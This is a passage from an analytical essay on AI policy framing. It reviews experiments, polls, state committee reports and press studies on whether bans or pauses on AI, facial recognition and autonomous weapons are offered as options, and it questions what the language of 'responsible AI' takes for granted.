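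Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably made the contrast sharper than it would be in ordinary life. The participants also rated groups one at a time and never had to pick one policy from a list, so a compromise effect could still appear when people have to pick.

Later work on radical flanks has tested violent tactics more than radical demands. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports that a violent group raised support for a peaceful one by half a standard deviation among 485 people in Britain, who read about a dispute over university catering. Among 455 people in the United States, who read about a campaign to ban fracking, the rise was 0.16 of a standard deviation and not statistically significant. Both American groups wanted the same ban and differed only in their methods. Violence can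 also reduce support for the cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics did so because people identified less with the movement, whereas Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for wider climate policies. Campaigners who cite the radical flank effect as a reason to demand a ban are therefore relying on evidence about violent tactics, such as breaking windows and throwing stones.

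### Texts about the dangers and benefits of AI

Longer texts have larger effects than single sentences. In May 2024, about 3,000 American adults read a short definition of AI, and some of them also read a mock news article of just over 400 words on either its benefits or its risks. The risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and the benefits article raised it by 0.24. The risk article also raised the importance people gave federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points, while the benefits article had no significant effect on that question. The survey had no question about a ban, so participants who had turned against AI could express it only by opposing its development or wanting more regulation. The results exclude people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The comparison group had no article to skip, so the remaining groups may have differed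 in patience as well as in what they had read.

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, did ask about a moratorium. In June 2024 they divided 1,985 Americans into four groups. One read about campaigns that used AI to deceive voters, two read about more ordinary uses such as organising a campaign or reaching voters, and one read nothing. Everyone then said whether powerful AI systems should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". Of those who had read nothing, 29% agreed, compared with 38% of those who had read about deception. With about 500 people in each group, the true increase could plausibly be from 3 to 15 percentage points. A second experiment, with 4,451 people, also found that reading about deception raised support for the moratorium, most clearly among Democrats, whichever party had deceived voters.

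Jungherr and colleagues find it worrying that examples of one kind of abuse led people to support stopping powerful AI in general. The researchers would prefer rules aimed at harmful uses, which would leave campaigns free to use AI in helpful ways. A supporter of a pause could answer that the deception is a sign of a wider failure to control the technology. The experiment doesn't settle this disagreement, but it shows that support for a moratorium can rise quickly when people learn of a particular abuse. Everyone answered the question about the moratorium, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a survey omits that question.

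Style seems to matter less than content. Many critics object to language that describes AI systems as if they were people, such as saying that a model "thinks". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes opinions. They edited news articles and other explanatory texts into two versions, one with human-like descriptions and one without, and gave each of 718 Americans one version. They measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace human workers. Overall, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the versions on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

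A further 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. Some of the drop in confidence may come from the questions, because Hou and colleagues asked different ones about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. They didn't ask about bans, but lower confidence in testing could matter for the choice between regulating and banning, because rules that allow AI under certain conditions often depend on tests.

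If these results carry over to the word "responsible", removing only that word from a consultation would probably change few answers. But a responsible-deployment framing usually also determines which question people answer, and none of the experiments on style varied the question.

Public support for autonomous weapons can depend greatly on the situation a question describes. Earlier polls that asked Americans about such weapons in the abstract found widespread opposition. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported two survey experiments in which people became more supportive of developing the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so too, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. In a 2023 experiment, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they believed autonomous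 weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control.

A person could reasonably want their own country to develop autonomous weapons while its rivals are free to do so, and still prefer a treaty that bans them for every country. An experiment that varies only what rivals are doing cannot distinguish that person from someone who opposes a ban. The results above are sometimes taken as evidence that opposition to autonomous weapons is shallow, but they may also reflect this preference for a ban that binds rivals too.

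Nearly all of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the reading. An effect might fade within a week, or grow as people met the same message again in the news. Hou and colleagues mention possible growth as a reason not to dismiss human-like language altogether. A single reading is also very different from the years of talk about responsible use that some critics blame for low support for bans.

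### What reaches legislators

The public rarely writes the list of options, so experiments on officials are more directly relevant to agendas. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* describes one that Daniel Schiff, who coded the federal AI documents, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran with a leading AI think tank in late 2021. They emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Each email contained a story about AI, expert information about AI or, for comparison, background on the think tank. It also presented AI policy as a matter of either ethics or technological and economic competition. They then recorded who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

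*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison emails and stories raised it by 34%, and concludes that the two were equally effective. The ethical and economic framings also did equally well. These are relative increases, so if 50 offices in every thousand had responded to the comparison email, a 34% increase would mean 67. Legislatures with more professional resources responded more strongly to both stories and expert information, as did those in states with less experience of AI.

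The result counts against the idea that legislators pay attention to AI only when somebody presents it as an economic race. It is weaker evidence about bans, because an office that clicks on a link about ethics may go on to consider a ban, an audit or nothing at all.

Experiments on other subjects also tend to measure attention. *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* describes emails that offered more than 6,000 Danish candidates a report tailored to them. The emails highlighted statistics on a problem, public concern about it, news stories, or the attention that rival parties gave it. Candidates were most likely to open the report when the email highlighted statistics or public concern, with about 27% doing so in each case. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials, each of which sent between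 5,946 and 11,212 emails about substance use to American policymakers. If such results apply to AI, both supporters and opponents of a ban could get policymakers' attention with a good story or a good poll.

In an experiment, local politicians in six Western countries showed more interest in a webinar on climate solutions when a climate scientist sent the invitation, but the extra interest did not lead to policy commitments.

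Effects on law are even harder to measure, and the experiments on AI so far have measured opinions and clicks instead. Any one legislature passes few laws on a technology, and many people influence each law over months or years. Researchers would need hundreds of similar bodies, such as town councils, about to decide the same question. They would then randomly assign each council one of several wordings of a briefing and wait for the votes.

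### An experiment that adds the ban

The largest recent experiment on AI regulation did not include bans. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal prioritized either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally, with the combination chosen at random. Respondents chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the gap between governments and firms or between national and international regulation.

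A person who wanted the police to stop using AI had to choose between two ways of regulating it, and would probably have chosen the one that emphasised safety. Some of the preference for safety may therefore come from people who would have preferred a ban. Leaving out a ban was reasonable because Lundgren and Tallberg wanted to learn how people weigh priorities within regulation. But a government could easily read the result as public agreement that AI should be regulated rather than banned, even though respondents could not choose a ban.

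Other surveys ask every respondent about bans. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has three statements about slowing AI development and three about banning advanced AI, such as a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. People could agree with both sets, so their answers can show how far support for slowing AI overlaps with support for banning it, but not whether support for slowing it would be higher or lower if the survey hadn't mentioned a ban. A search of recent preprints found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that randomly varied whether people could choose a ban or a pause.

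Police use of live facial recognition would suit such an experiment, because a ban on it is easy to describe and some cities have adopted one. Every participant would read the same facts about arrests, false matches, the scanning of passers-by and the drawbacks of doing without the technology. Half would then read an introduction about how police should use it responsibly, and the other half would read one about whether police should use it at all. Within each half, some people would choose from a list of three policies and others from the same list plus a ban. Comparing the groups would show the effect of the frame separately from the effect of leaving the ban off the list.

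The table gives invented results for the two lists. When the list has three policies, 35% of people choose licensing. The other rows show what might happen when the researchers add a ban.

| | Yearly statistics | Conditions of use | Licensing | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on the list | 20% | 45% | 35% | Not offered |
| Ban added, fixed preferences | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Ban added, compromise effect | 12% | 36% | 42% | 10% |
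| Ban added, backlash | 22% | 48% | 25% | 5% |

If people have fixed preferences, adding the ban can only take support away from the other policies. In the second row, many people who had chosen licensing wanted a ban but could not choose one from the short list. In the third row, licensing gains support because it now looks moderate, just as the $240 camera did. In the last row, the ban makes licensing look like part of an extreme programme, and some people switch to looser rules.

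Real results would be harder to interpret, because a compromise effect could push some people towards licensing while others left it for the ban. The researchers could deal with this by asking everyone afterwards to choose between just two options, licensing and conditions of use. If people's preferences are fixed, the list they saw earlier should not affect this choice.

The experiment would need about 1,500 people for each list to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for licensing from 35% to 40%. Another group could see a list with an extra option at the permissive end, such as letting each police force make its own rules. If that changed the popularity of conditions of use, the effect would not be limited to bans. A further group could see a two-year moratorium in place of the ban, since people who reject a permanent rule may accept a temporary one. Asking everyone again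 a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

The researchers could also repeat the experiment with council members and their staff, who may react differently from the public. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. Small groups of officials could then negotiate a single rule, with a ban as an option in only some groups. If those groups settled on stricter rules even though most of their members preferred the rule on offer to the ban, the compromise effect would be a more likely explanation than bargaining power.

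## What polls find when a ban or pause is on the list

No experiment has yet varied whether people can choose a ban, but a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American pollster, came close. It asked 1,007 likely voters a series of questions, each offering a choice between two policies for advanced AI. Three of the questions covered every pairing of no regulation, "regulatory guardrails" and a ban.

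The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked voters about a moratorium, which the institute calls a ban. It would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones, until research had proved the new ones safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was guardrails, which 66% preferred. A journalist could therefore use the same poll to report that either most voters or only a fifth of them want to stop more powerful AI.

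The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a similar result for local data centres. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted a ban. Support for an identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had guardrails, and 47% chose the guardrails. The institute concludes that people were mainly rejecting the lack of rules.

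Voters whose preferences stayed the same throughout could produce these results. A voter who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban when the alternative is no regulation and reject it when the alternative is guardrails. At least 42% of the sample chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails.

However, the descriptions of both policies were generous. The guardrails were said to include "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control", but many people want a ban because they doubt that anyone knows how to prevent these things. The description of the ban left out the lost benefits and the risk that developers in other countries would carry on. A question that included these doubts might have produced a different split.

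The institute recruited its respondents from online panels that anyone can join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves such polls out of its comparison of surveys because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel. Random clicking would push a two-way choice towards an even split, so it probably doesn't explain a result of 66% to 21%. Volunteers may still differ from other voters, and the exact percentages are less reliable than the large drop in the ban's support, which occurred among the same people.

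### Questions without a ban

Most polls on AI policy ask about the speed of development or the amount of regulation. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Other pollsters have found similar shares saying "too quickly". In February, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63%, with 16% unsure, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in a May poll.

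These answers are consistent, but they don't show what respondents want done about the pace. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a ban, a licensing law, or just more time for schools and employers to adapt. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said that keeping AI under human control should be an important government priority, and the same was true of promoting innovation.

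Questions about the amount of regulation can also obscure support for a ban. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 adults whether there was too little AI regulation, about the right amount or too much, and 68% said too little. Someone who wants to outlaw frontier AI would presumably give that answer, as would someone who only wants companies to publish more test results. In a December 2025 poll, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose careful development, but voters who opposed any further development had no option to say so.

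Worry about AI is also a poor guide to support for a ban. The surveys that Roser compared all found more Americans negative than positive about AI, though their answer options differed. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it and only 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Such concern can lead people to favour either a ban or guardrails. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 21% chose the ban over guardrails.

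### Pauses with conditions

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts public support for that pause at about 60%, the level YouGov's American polls found at the time. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 2,400 Americans that spring, using more neutral wording and allowing them to answer that they neither supported nor opposed a pause. It estimated support at 51% and opposition at 25%.

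A six-month pause ends on a known date. Many later questions replaced the date with a condition:

- In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of 1,509 adults in summer 2025 favoured pausing work on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". Another 16% opposed the pause and 17% were unsure.
- In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter, 64% said that developers should not build superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, as Roussel and colleagues report.
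- In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them".

Supporters of regulation and supporters of a ban can both agree with such statements. Someone who expects companies to prove their systems safe within a year may see the condition as an ordinary safety test, while someone who thinks no company ever will would see it as a permanent ban. In Verasight's question, the pause ends once there are stronger regulations, so people who mainly want regulation could support it to hurry legislators.

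At least 48% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents both agreed with the statement about control and chose guardrails over a ban, since 82% did the first and 66% did the second. Those answers could be consistent, because the ban covered anything more powerful than today's AI, while the statement covered only AI smarter than humans. A voter could want to allow the next model but forbid superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe. If everyone answered both questions, at least a third of adults supported both policies.

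Pollsters could separate these groups with follow-up questions about who should decide whether a system is safe, and what should happen if no company has met the condition after ten years. People who would let development go ahead even then want something closer to a time-limited pause than a ban.

How much a ban covers may explain why some other results seem to conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans in September 2026 wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The same month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These views are consistent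 if people see a pause as a way of slowing down and superintelligence as separate from the AI they already use. But the bill combines a pause with a ban, so support for it doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

### Facial recognition and autonomous weapons

The British government's survey on facial recognition let people reject the technology, and 8% said using live facial recognition against crime was "never acceptable". Choosing that answer is not the same as supporting a legal ban, but people who want a ban would probably choose it. The Home Office reports that two in three people supported police use of facial recognition, and the policing minister says this support depends on "the necessary safeguards".

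About a third of people therefore did not express support, though far fewer ruled out the live version. The two figures come from different questions, so the gap between them only roughly indicates how many people were undecided or would accept some uses but not others. Some of these people might prefer a moratorium. Some supporters might too, because "yes, with safeguards" could mean that police should continue while Parliament writes the rules or that they should stop until it has written them. The minister used the survey to support a plan for wider use, but the results are compatible with either reading.

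In 2019, the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, which was campaigning for a moratorium on government use of face recognition, asked the state's voters about one directly, and 79% supported it. In the same poll, 91% said the state needed to regulate the technology, so at least 70% wanted both. Earlier that year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, asked Americans whether the government should strictly limit facial recognition. Only 26% said yes, and 18% supported strict limits if they came at the expense of public safety.

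The two groups got such different results because they asked about different policies, and neither needed to falsify anything. A sponsor can also choose which costs to mention. The same caution applies to polls on frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, found majority support for waiting until it is safe. The AI Policy Institute, whose report presents voters as favouring "safe deployment" over a ban, found majority support for the guardrails it had described favourably. Readers can best protect themselves by reading the full question and looking for a poll by a sponsor with the opposite interest.

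The best-known international poll on autonomous weapons also came from a campaign. Ipsos surveyed adults in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against such weapons, and published the results in early 2021. Just over 60% opposed using autonomous weapons in war, and about a fifth supported it. The answer options did not include a treaty or a rule requiring a human to approve each attack. Some people who opposed using the weapons might be satisfied with that rule, and others might still want their own country to have them if its rivals do.

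The table shows how far results depend on the options. "Most restrictive" means only the strictest answer available in that question.

| Topic | Poll | Options offered | Share choosing the most restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Labow, 2026 | Developing too fast, about right, too slowly | 64% |
| AI in general | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | Too little regulation, about right, too much | 68% |
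| AI in general | Fox News, 2025 | Careful or rapid development | About 80% |
| Frontier AI | YouGov, 2023 | Support or oppose a six-month pause | About 60% |
| Frontier AI | Verasight, 2025 | Favour or oppose a pause until stronger regulations | 67% |
| Frontier AI | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Frontier AI | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Temporary ban or guardrails | 21% |
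| Superintelligence | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Agree or disagree: not until companies can control it | 82% |
| Live facial recognition | Home Office, 2025 | A choice of answers that included "never acceptable" | 8% |
| Face recognition | ACLU of Massachusetts, 2019 | Support or oppose a moratorium | 79% |
| Autonomous weapons | Ipsos, 2021 | Support or oppose use in war | Just over 60% |

### Agreement and attention

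The largest share in the table comes from a statement to which people could answer only that they agreed, disagreed or were unsure. Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads to them, particularly when they have no firm view. In an experiment that the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1981, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions were, and about 57% of another group agreed with the opposite statement.

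Agreement bias could help explain a pattern in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Its three agree-or-disagree statements about controlling AI drew 82% to 86% agreement, while three proposals for federal oversight, presented with arguments on both sides, drew 59% to 71% support. The proposals also differed from the statements in substance, so the gap doesn't measure the bias. To measure it, the institute could have asked half the sample whether they agreed that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before they can demonstrate control.

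Many people also give AI policy little thought. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that on some questions about AI, the percentage of people who say they are not sure reaches the low 20s. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked voters in June to name the most important political issue in their own words, and 32% gave answers about the economy. Climate had its own category, with 1%, but AI did not. In the same week, 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important issue. Opinions on subjects that people seldom think about can shift easily, as they did when people read about deceptive election campaigns.

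### How much demand there is for a ban

If the alternative is no regulation, most American voters seem to prefer at least a temporary ban on more powerful AI. Lack of public acceptance is therefore probably not the only reason some debates leave out a ban. But a ban doesn't appear to be most voters' first choice. Only 21% chose it over guardrails, although some of the 13% who were unsure might also prefer it.

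Neither comparison shows whether leaving a ban off the agenda weakens the final rule. In the agenda-setter model, that depends on whether a majority prefers the ban to the minister's original proposal, which often falls between strong guardrails and no rules. The proposal might be voluntary testing, for example. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of its respondents preferred required government review of AI models to voluntary review, but it did not ask them to choose between voluntary review and a ban. If most would choose the ban, a legislature that considered only voluntary review and no regulation would leave out an option that could change the result.

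## Which options official reports, companies and the press discuss

Most American voters seem to prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation. But when Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed the reports of 18 state AI committees in *Regulating AI*, they observed that "the possibility of slowing or refusing AI adoption was largely absent".

### State AI committees

A state AI committee is a group that a legislature or governor asks to study the technology and recommend policies. To find the committees, the researchers ran up to 64 Google searches for each state and checked the first ten results of each. They found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. The reports run from 5 to 100 pages, and nearly all date from 2023 to 2025.

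The researchers developed their coding categories from seven randomly chosen reports, and one researcher applied them to all 18. For each of nine areas, such as health, a report scored 0 if it left out the benefits of AI, 1 if it mentioned them briefly and 2 if it discussed them in substance. They scored risks the same way, so across all the reports an area could score up to 36 for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. The committees described benefits in agriculture but no risks.

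The remark about slowing or refusing AI has weaker support than these scores because it reflects the researchers' general impression, not a count. The coding categories include human oversight, data privacy, transparency and tax incentives for AI companies, but not a ban, a moratorium or a decision to do without a system. The word "largely" also allows for exceptions, and New Jersey's report may be one. It acknowledges that some people would rather wait until they understand generative AI better, but rejects waiting because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay".

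The committees recommended few other strict measures. Texas proposed mandatory risk assessments for high-risk AI, but Vermont advised against any new AI-specific regulation, and several committees mainly recommended further study or additional committees. The lack of bans may therefore reflect a general reluctance to recommend anything binding. But Migineishvili and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the political scientist Srinivas Parinandi and others, which found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI.

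The options may be missing because of who advised the committees. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues think industry also played a central role in most other states, but they give figures only for New Jersey.

The committees' instructions are another possible reason. Connecticut's group had to recommend ways for the state government to use AI ethically and equitably, and Wisconsin's task force was supposed to help the state "capitalize on" generative AI. Whoever their witnesses were, both groups would have had to go beyond their instructions to recommend refusing the technology. The people who wrote those instructions had therefore set much of the agenda before the first meeting.

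The risks the committees discussed are also better suited to safeguards than to bans. The researchers compared the reports with 65 research documents that classify the risks of AI. Half of the reports mentioned that AI can work less well for some groups, compared with 17% of the research documents. Better testing could at least reduce that problem. None of the reports mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, a risk that appears in 48% of the research documents and is a common argument for pausing frontier AI. A state committee might reasonably leave that risk to the federal government, but officials who don't discuss it have little reason to consider a pause.

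### Frames in the press and in Congress

News coverage gave bans little space in the 2010s. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and searched these for phrases typical of four frames: Competition, Killer Robots, World Without Work and Economic Gold Rush. Only 2.6% of the AI articles contained any of these phrases.

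Competition was the most common, with 1,702 uses, and Killer Robots the least common, with 480. The two were almost level in 2015, when campaigners against autonomous weapons were especially active, but by 2020 Competition led by 728 to 96. The researchers counted an article under Killer Robots if the word "ban" or "prohibition" appeared close to a mention of AI, so at most 480 articles, about 0.4% of those on AI, met this condition. The search would have missed articles about banning facial recognition that didn't mention AI near those words.

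About a quarter of all uses of the four frames came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute company press releases. These services accounted for 45% of the uses of Economic Gold Rush but less than 8% of the uses of Killer Robots. The count therefore overstates how often journalists wrote about AI as a source of wealth.

The competition frame can support some bans. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), Boine traces the idea of an AI "Cold War" from a computer's victory at the board game Go in 2016 to American laws on computer chips. Boine argues that this story made export controls seem natural and international cooperation on safety seem naive. Export controls are bans that restrict a rival, and the same story makes it harder to argue for a ban that would restrict American developers. Boine relies on case studies, which can't show whether the United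 States would have adopted the controls without this story.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether legislators follow when the public changes how it talks about AI. Schiff used keywords to identify three frames (innovation, ethics and competition) in 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019.

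In one statistical model, which allowed for trends in the data, Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. When public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually varied, Congress's tweets rose by 22% of their weekly average. The increase was 20% for tweets about innovation and 13% for tweets about ethics, but the ethics result was not statistically significant. A second model gave similar results. It was used to test whether attention from the public, Congress or the newspaper predicted attention from the other two over the next two weeks.

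Members of Congress posted only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The public tweets came from people who chose to use an AI hashtag, and only 5% of those tweets mentioned ethics. The share of Congress's AI tweets that used the ethics frame grew from almost none to about half. Campaigners, academics or events may have caused this growth, but it doesn't show rising interest in bans, because supporters of milder rules could use the ethics frame too.

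The option of slowing AI development is easier to see in more recent work. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software to find recurring topics in 371,312 news articles and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, from 2018 onwards. They also held 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identify three main debates: how developers should build AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a colleague, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. Interviewees who discussed moral questions tended to emphasise either the benefits or the risks, but not both. Several called for regulation, while many others favoured unrestricted development.

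Anthis and colleagues warn that arguments for slowing AI can backfire. When campaigners argue that governments need strict rules because superintelligence is coming, investors may remember only that it is coming. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of slowing AI, with a critical role in the decision to start the company. They did not measure how often such arguments backfire.

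### A threat frame in Britain

In March 2023, the British government planned to rely on existing regulators and pass no new AI law. By November, it had hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test advanced models. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) attributes this shift to a sense of crisis after the release of new generative AI models and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity.

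The shift did not include a pause. An earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024), repeats a question from the AI critic Meredith Whittaker: if developers think their technology is so dangerous, why don't they stop? Cheung answers that people expect large benefits from AI and hope that regulation can preserve them while removing the dangers. The British government took the threat seriously but still had that hope.

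It also had few other options, because most of the leading developers were American. Chatham House, a British research institute, lists framing as one of four factors that determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance. The others are who has legitimate authority, whether institutions for coordination already exist, and whether the main actors' incentives align. Framing AI as a threat may therefore be enough on its own to create a new institute, but not to stop developers in another country.

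### What "responsible AI" takes for granted

The phrase "responsible AI" partly descends from "responsible research and innovation", which *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as the slogan of much European research. Schiff explains that this movement wanted the public to have more say over new technologies and questioned the assumption that innovation is always good. It could also stop a project. In 2011, British research funders postponed a small geoengineering test that would have sprayed water from a balloon, after a review of whether the scientists had met conditions for responsible innovation. The scientists cancelled the test the following year, partly because of a patent dispute.

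Companies and governments adapted this language to AI in the late 2010s. Google and Microsoft published AI principles in 2018. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Union set out seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", including human oversight, privacy and accountability. The same year, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for "responsible stewardship" of AI. Governments later issued declarations on "responsible" military AI. The word also appears in research on official policy. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of the strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, uses the label "Governance Advocates" for those that put more emphasis on ethics, regulation and responsible deployment.

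Suppose a hospital promises to "use AI responsibly" to diagnose patients. The promise takes three things for granted:

1. The hospital will use the AI. "Responsibly" describes only how it will do so.
2. Any harm comes from a defect or mistake that the hospital can correct. This leaves out harms that occur when the system works as intended, such as doctors losing skills that they no longer practise.
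3. The hospital can judge whether its own use is responsible. A regulator or court may also have a role, but the promise does not require one.

Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark found the first assumption in a 2019 study of seven prominent statements on ethical AI. The statements dealt with how to design and use AI systems but hardly considered whether to build them. Migineishvili and colleagues found something like the second in the state reports, where committees often responded to biased algorithms by proposing risk assessments. The researchers ask what officials should do if developers cannot fix a model because the necessary data does not exist, and one answer would be not to use the model.

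The third assumption is less stable, because people disagree about who is responsible. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that few defined responsibility and that they assigned it to different people. Among the professionals Anthis and colleagues interviewed, some blamed developers for harm, some blamed the people who applied the technology, and many blamed the data.

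None of these assumptions is logically necessary. A hospital could decide that the only responsible course is not to use AI for diagnosis. The original 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. So "responsible" can describe a refusal, though people more often use it to describe how to proceed.

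### The dispute over ethics-washing

Some critics say companies use this language for "ethics-washing", which means promoting voluntary ethics to avoid binding rules. In 2018, Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, described ethics as a possible escape from regulation. In 2021, Ben Green wrote that hardly anyone in the technology industry opposes ethics, so the dispute is over what ethics requires and who gets to define it. The same year, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Among computer science professors at four leading North American universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies.

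These arguments do not all need the same evidence. The funding figures show that companies had an opportunity to influence research, but not that professors changed their conclusions. Wagner proposed tests for voluntary ethics instead of dismissing all of it. The tests included independent oversight and a clear account of how a company's commitments relate to the law.

Defenders of companies' ethical principles reply that these have led companies to give up products and contracts. Google's 2018 principles ruled out some uses of AI, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Thousands of Google's staff had protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company had just told staff it would not renew it. When Microsoft published a new version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2022, it said it would withdraw tools that claimed to infer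 emotions from faces, and it restricted access to its facial recognition.

Google's later conduct supports the critics. In 2019, it announced an outside AI ethics council and dissolved it little more than a week later, after a dispute over the members. In February 2025, it deleted the list of AI uses it had said it would not pursue. The list had lasted more than six years, so it was more than a slogan, but Google could remove it without outside approval. Repealing a law against the same uses would have required a legislature to act.

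A dispute in the EU's expert group gives each side some support. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, had worked on a list of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He wrote in 2019 that industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase, and that the published guidelines referred only to "critical concerns". But less than three months later, the same group recommended a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale, so discussing ethics had delayed a call for prohibition but not prevented one. The EU has since outlawed some forms of social scoring.

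The critics' case is stronger for the period before 2023. *Future Shock* (Leslie and Perini, 2024) describes an international governance crisis when generative AI arrived. People in industry, government and universities had spent years developing standards for responsible AI, but there was still little effective regulation. But legislatures might have been just as slow without the voluntary principles, since most had not tried to regulate AI before. To show that the principles caused the delay, critics would need cases in which officials dropped a planned law because companies had made promises.

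### What published texts leave out

When a state report leaves out a ban, readers can't tell whether the committee rejected the idea or never considered it. Migineishvili and colleagues did not interview committee members, and they acknowledge that they don't know the officials' personal views.

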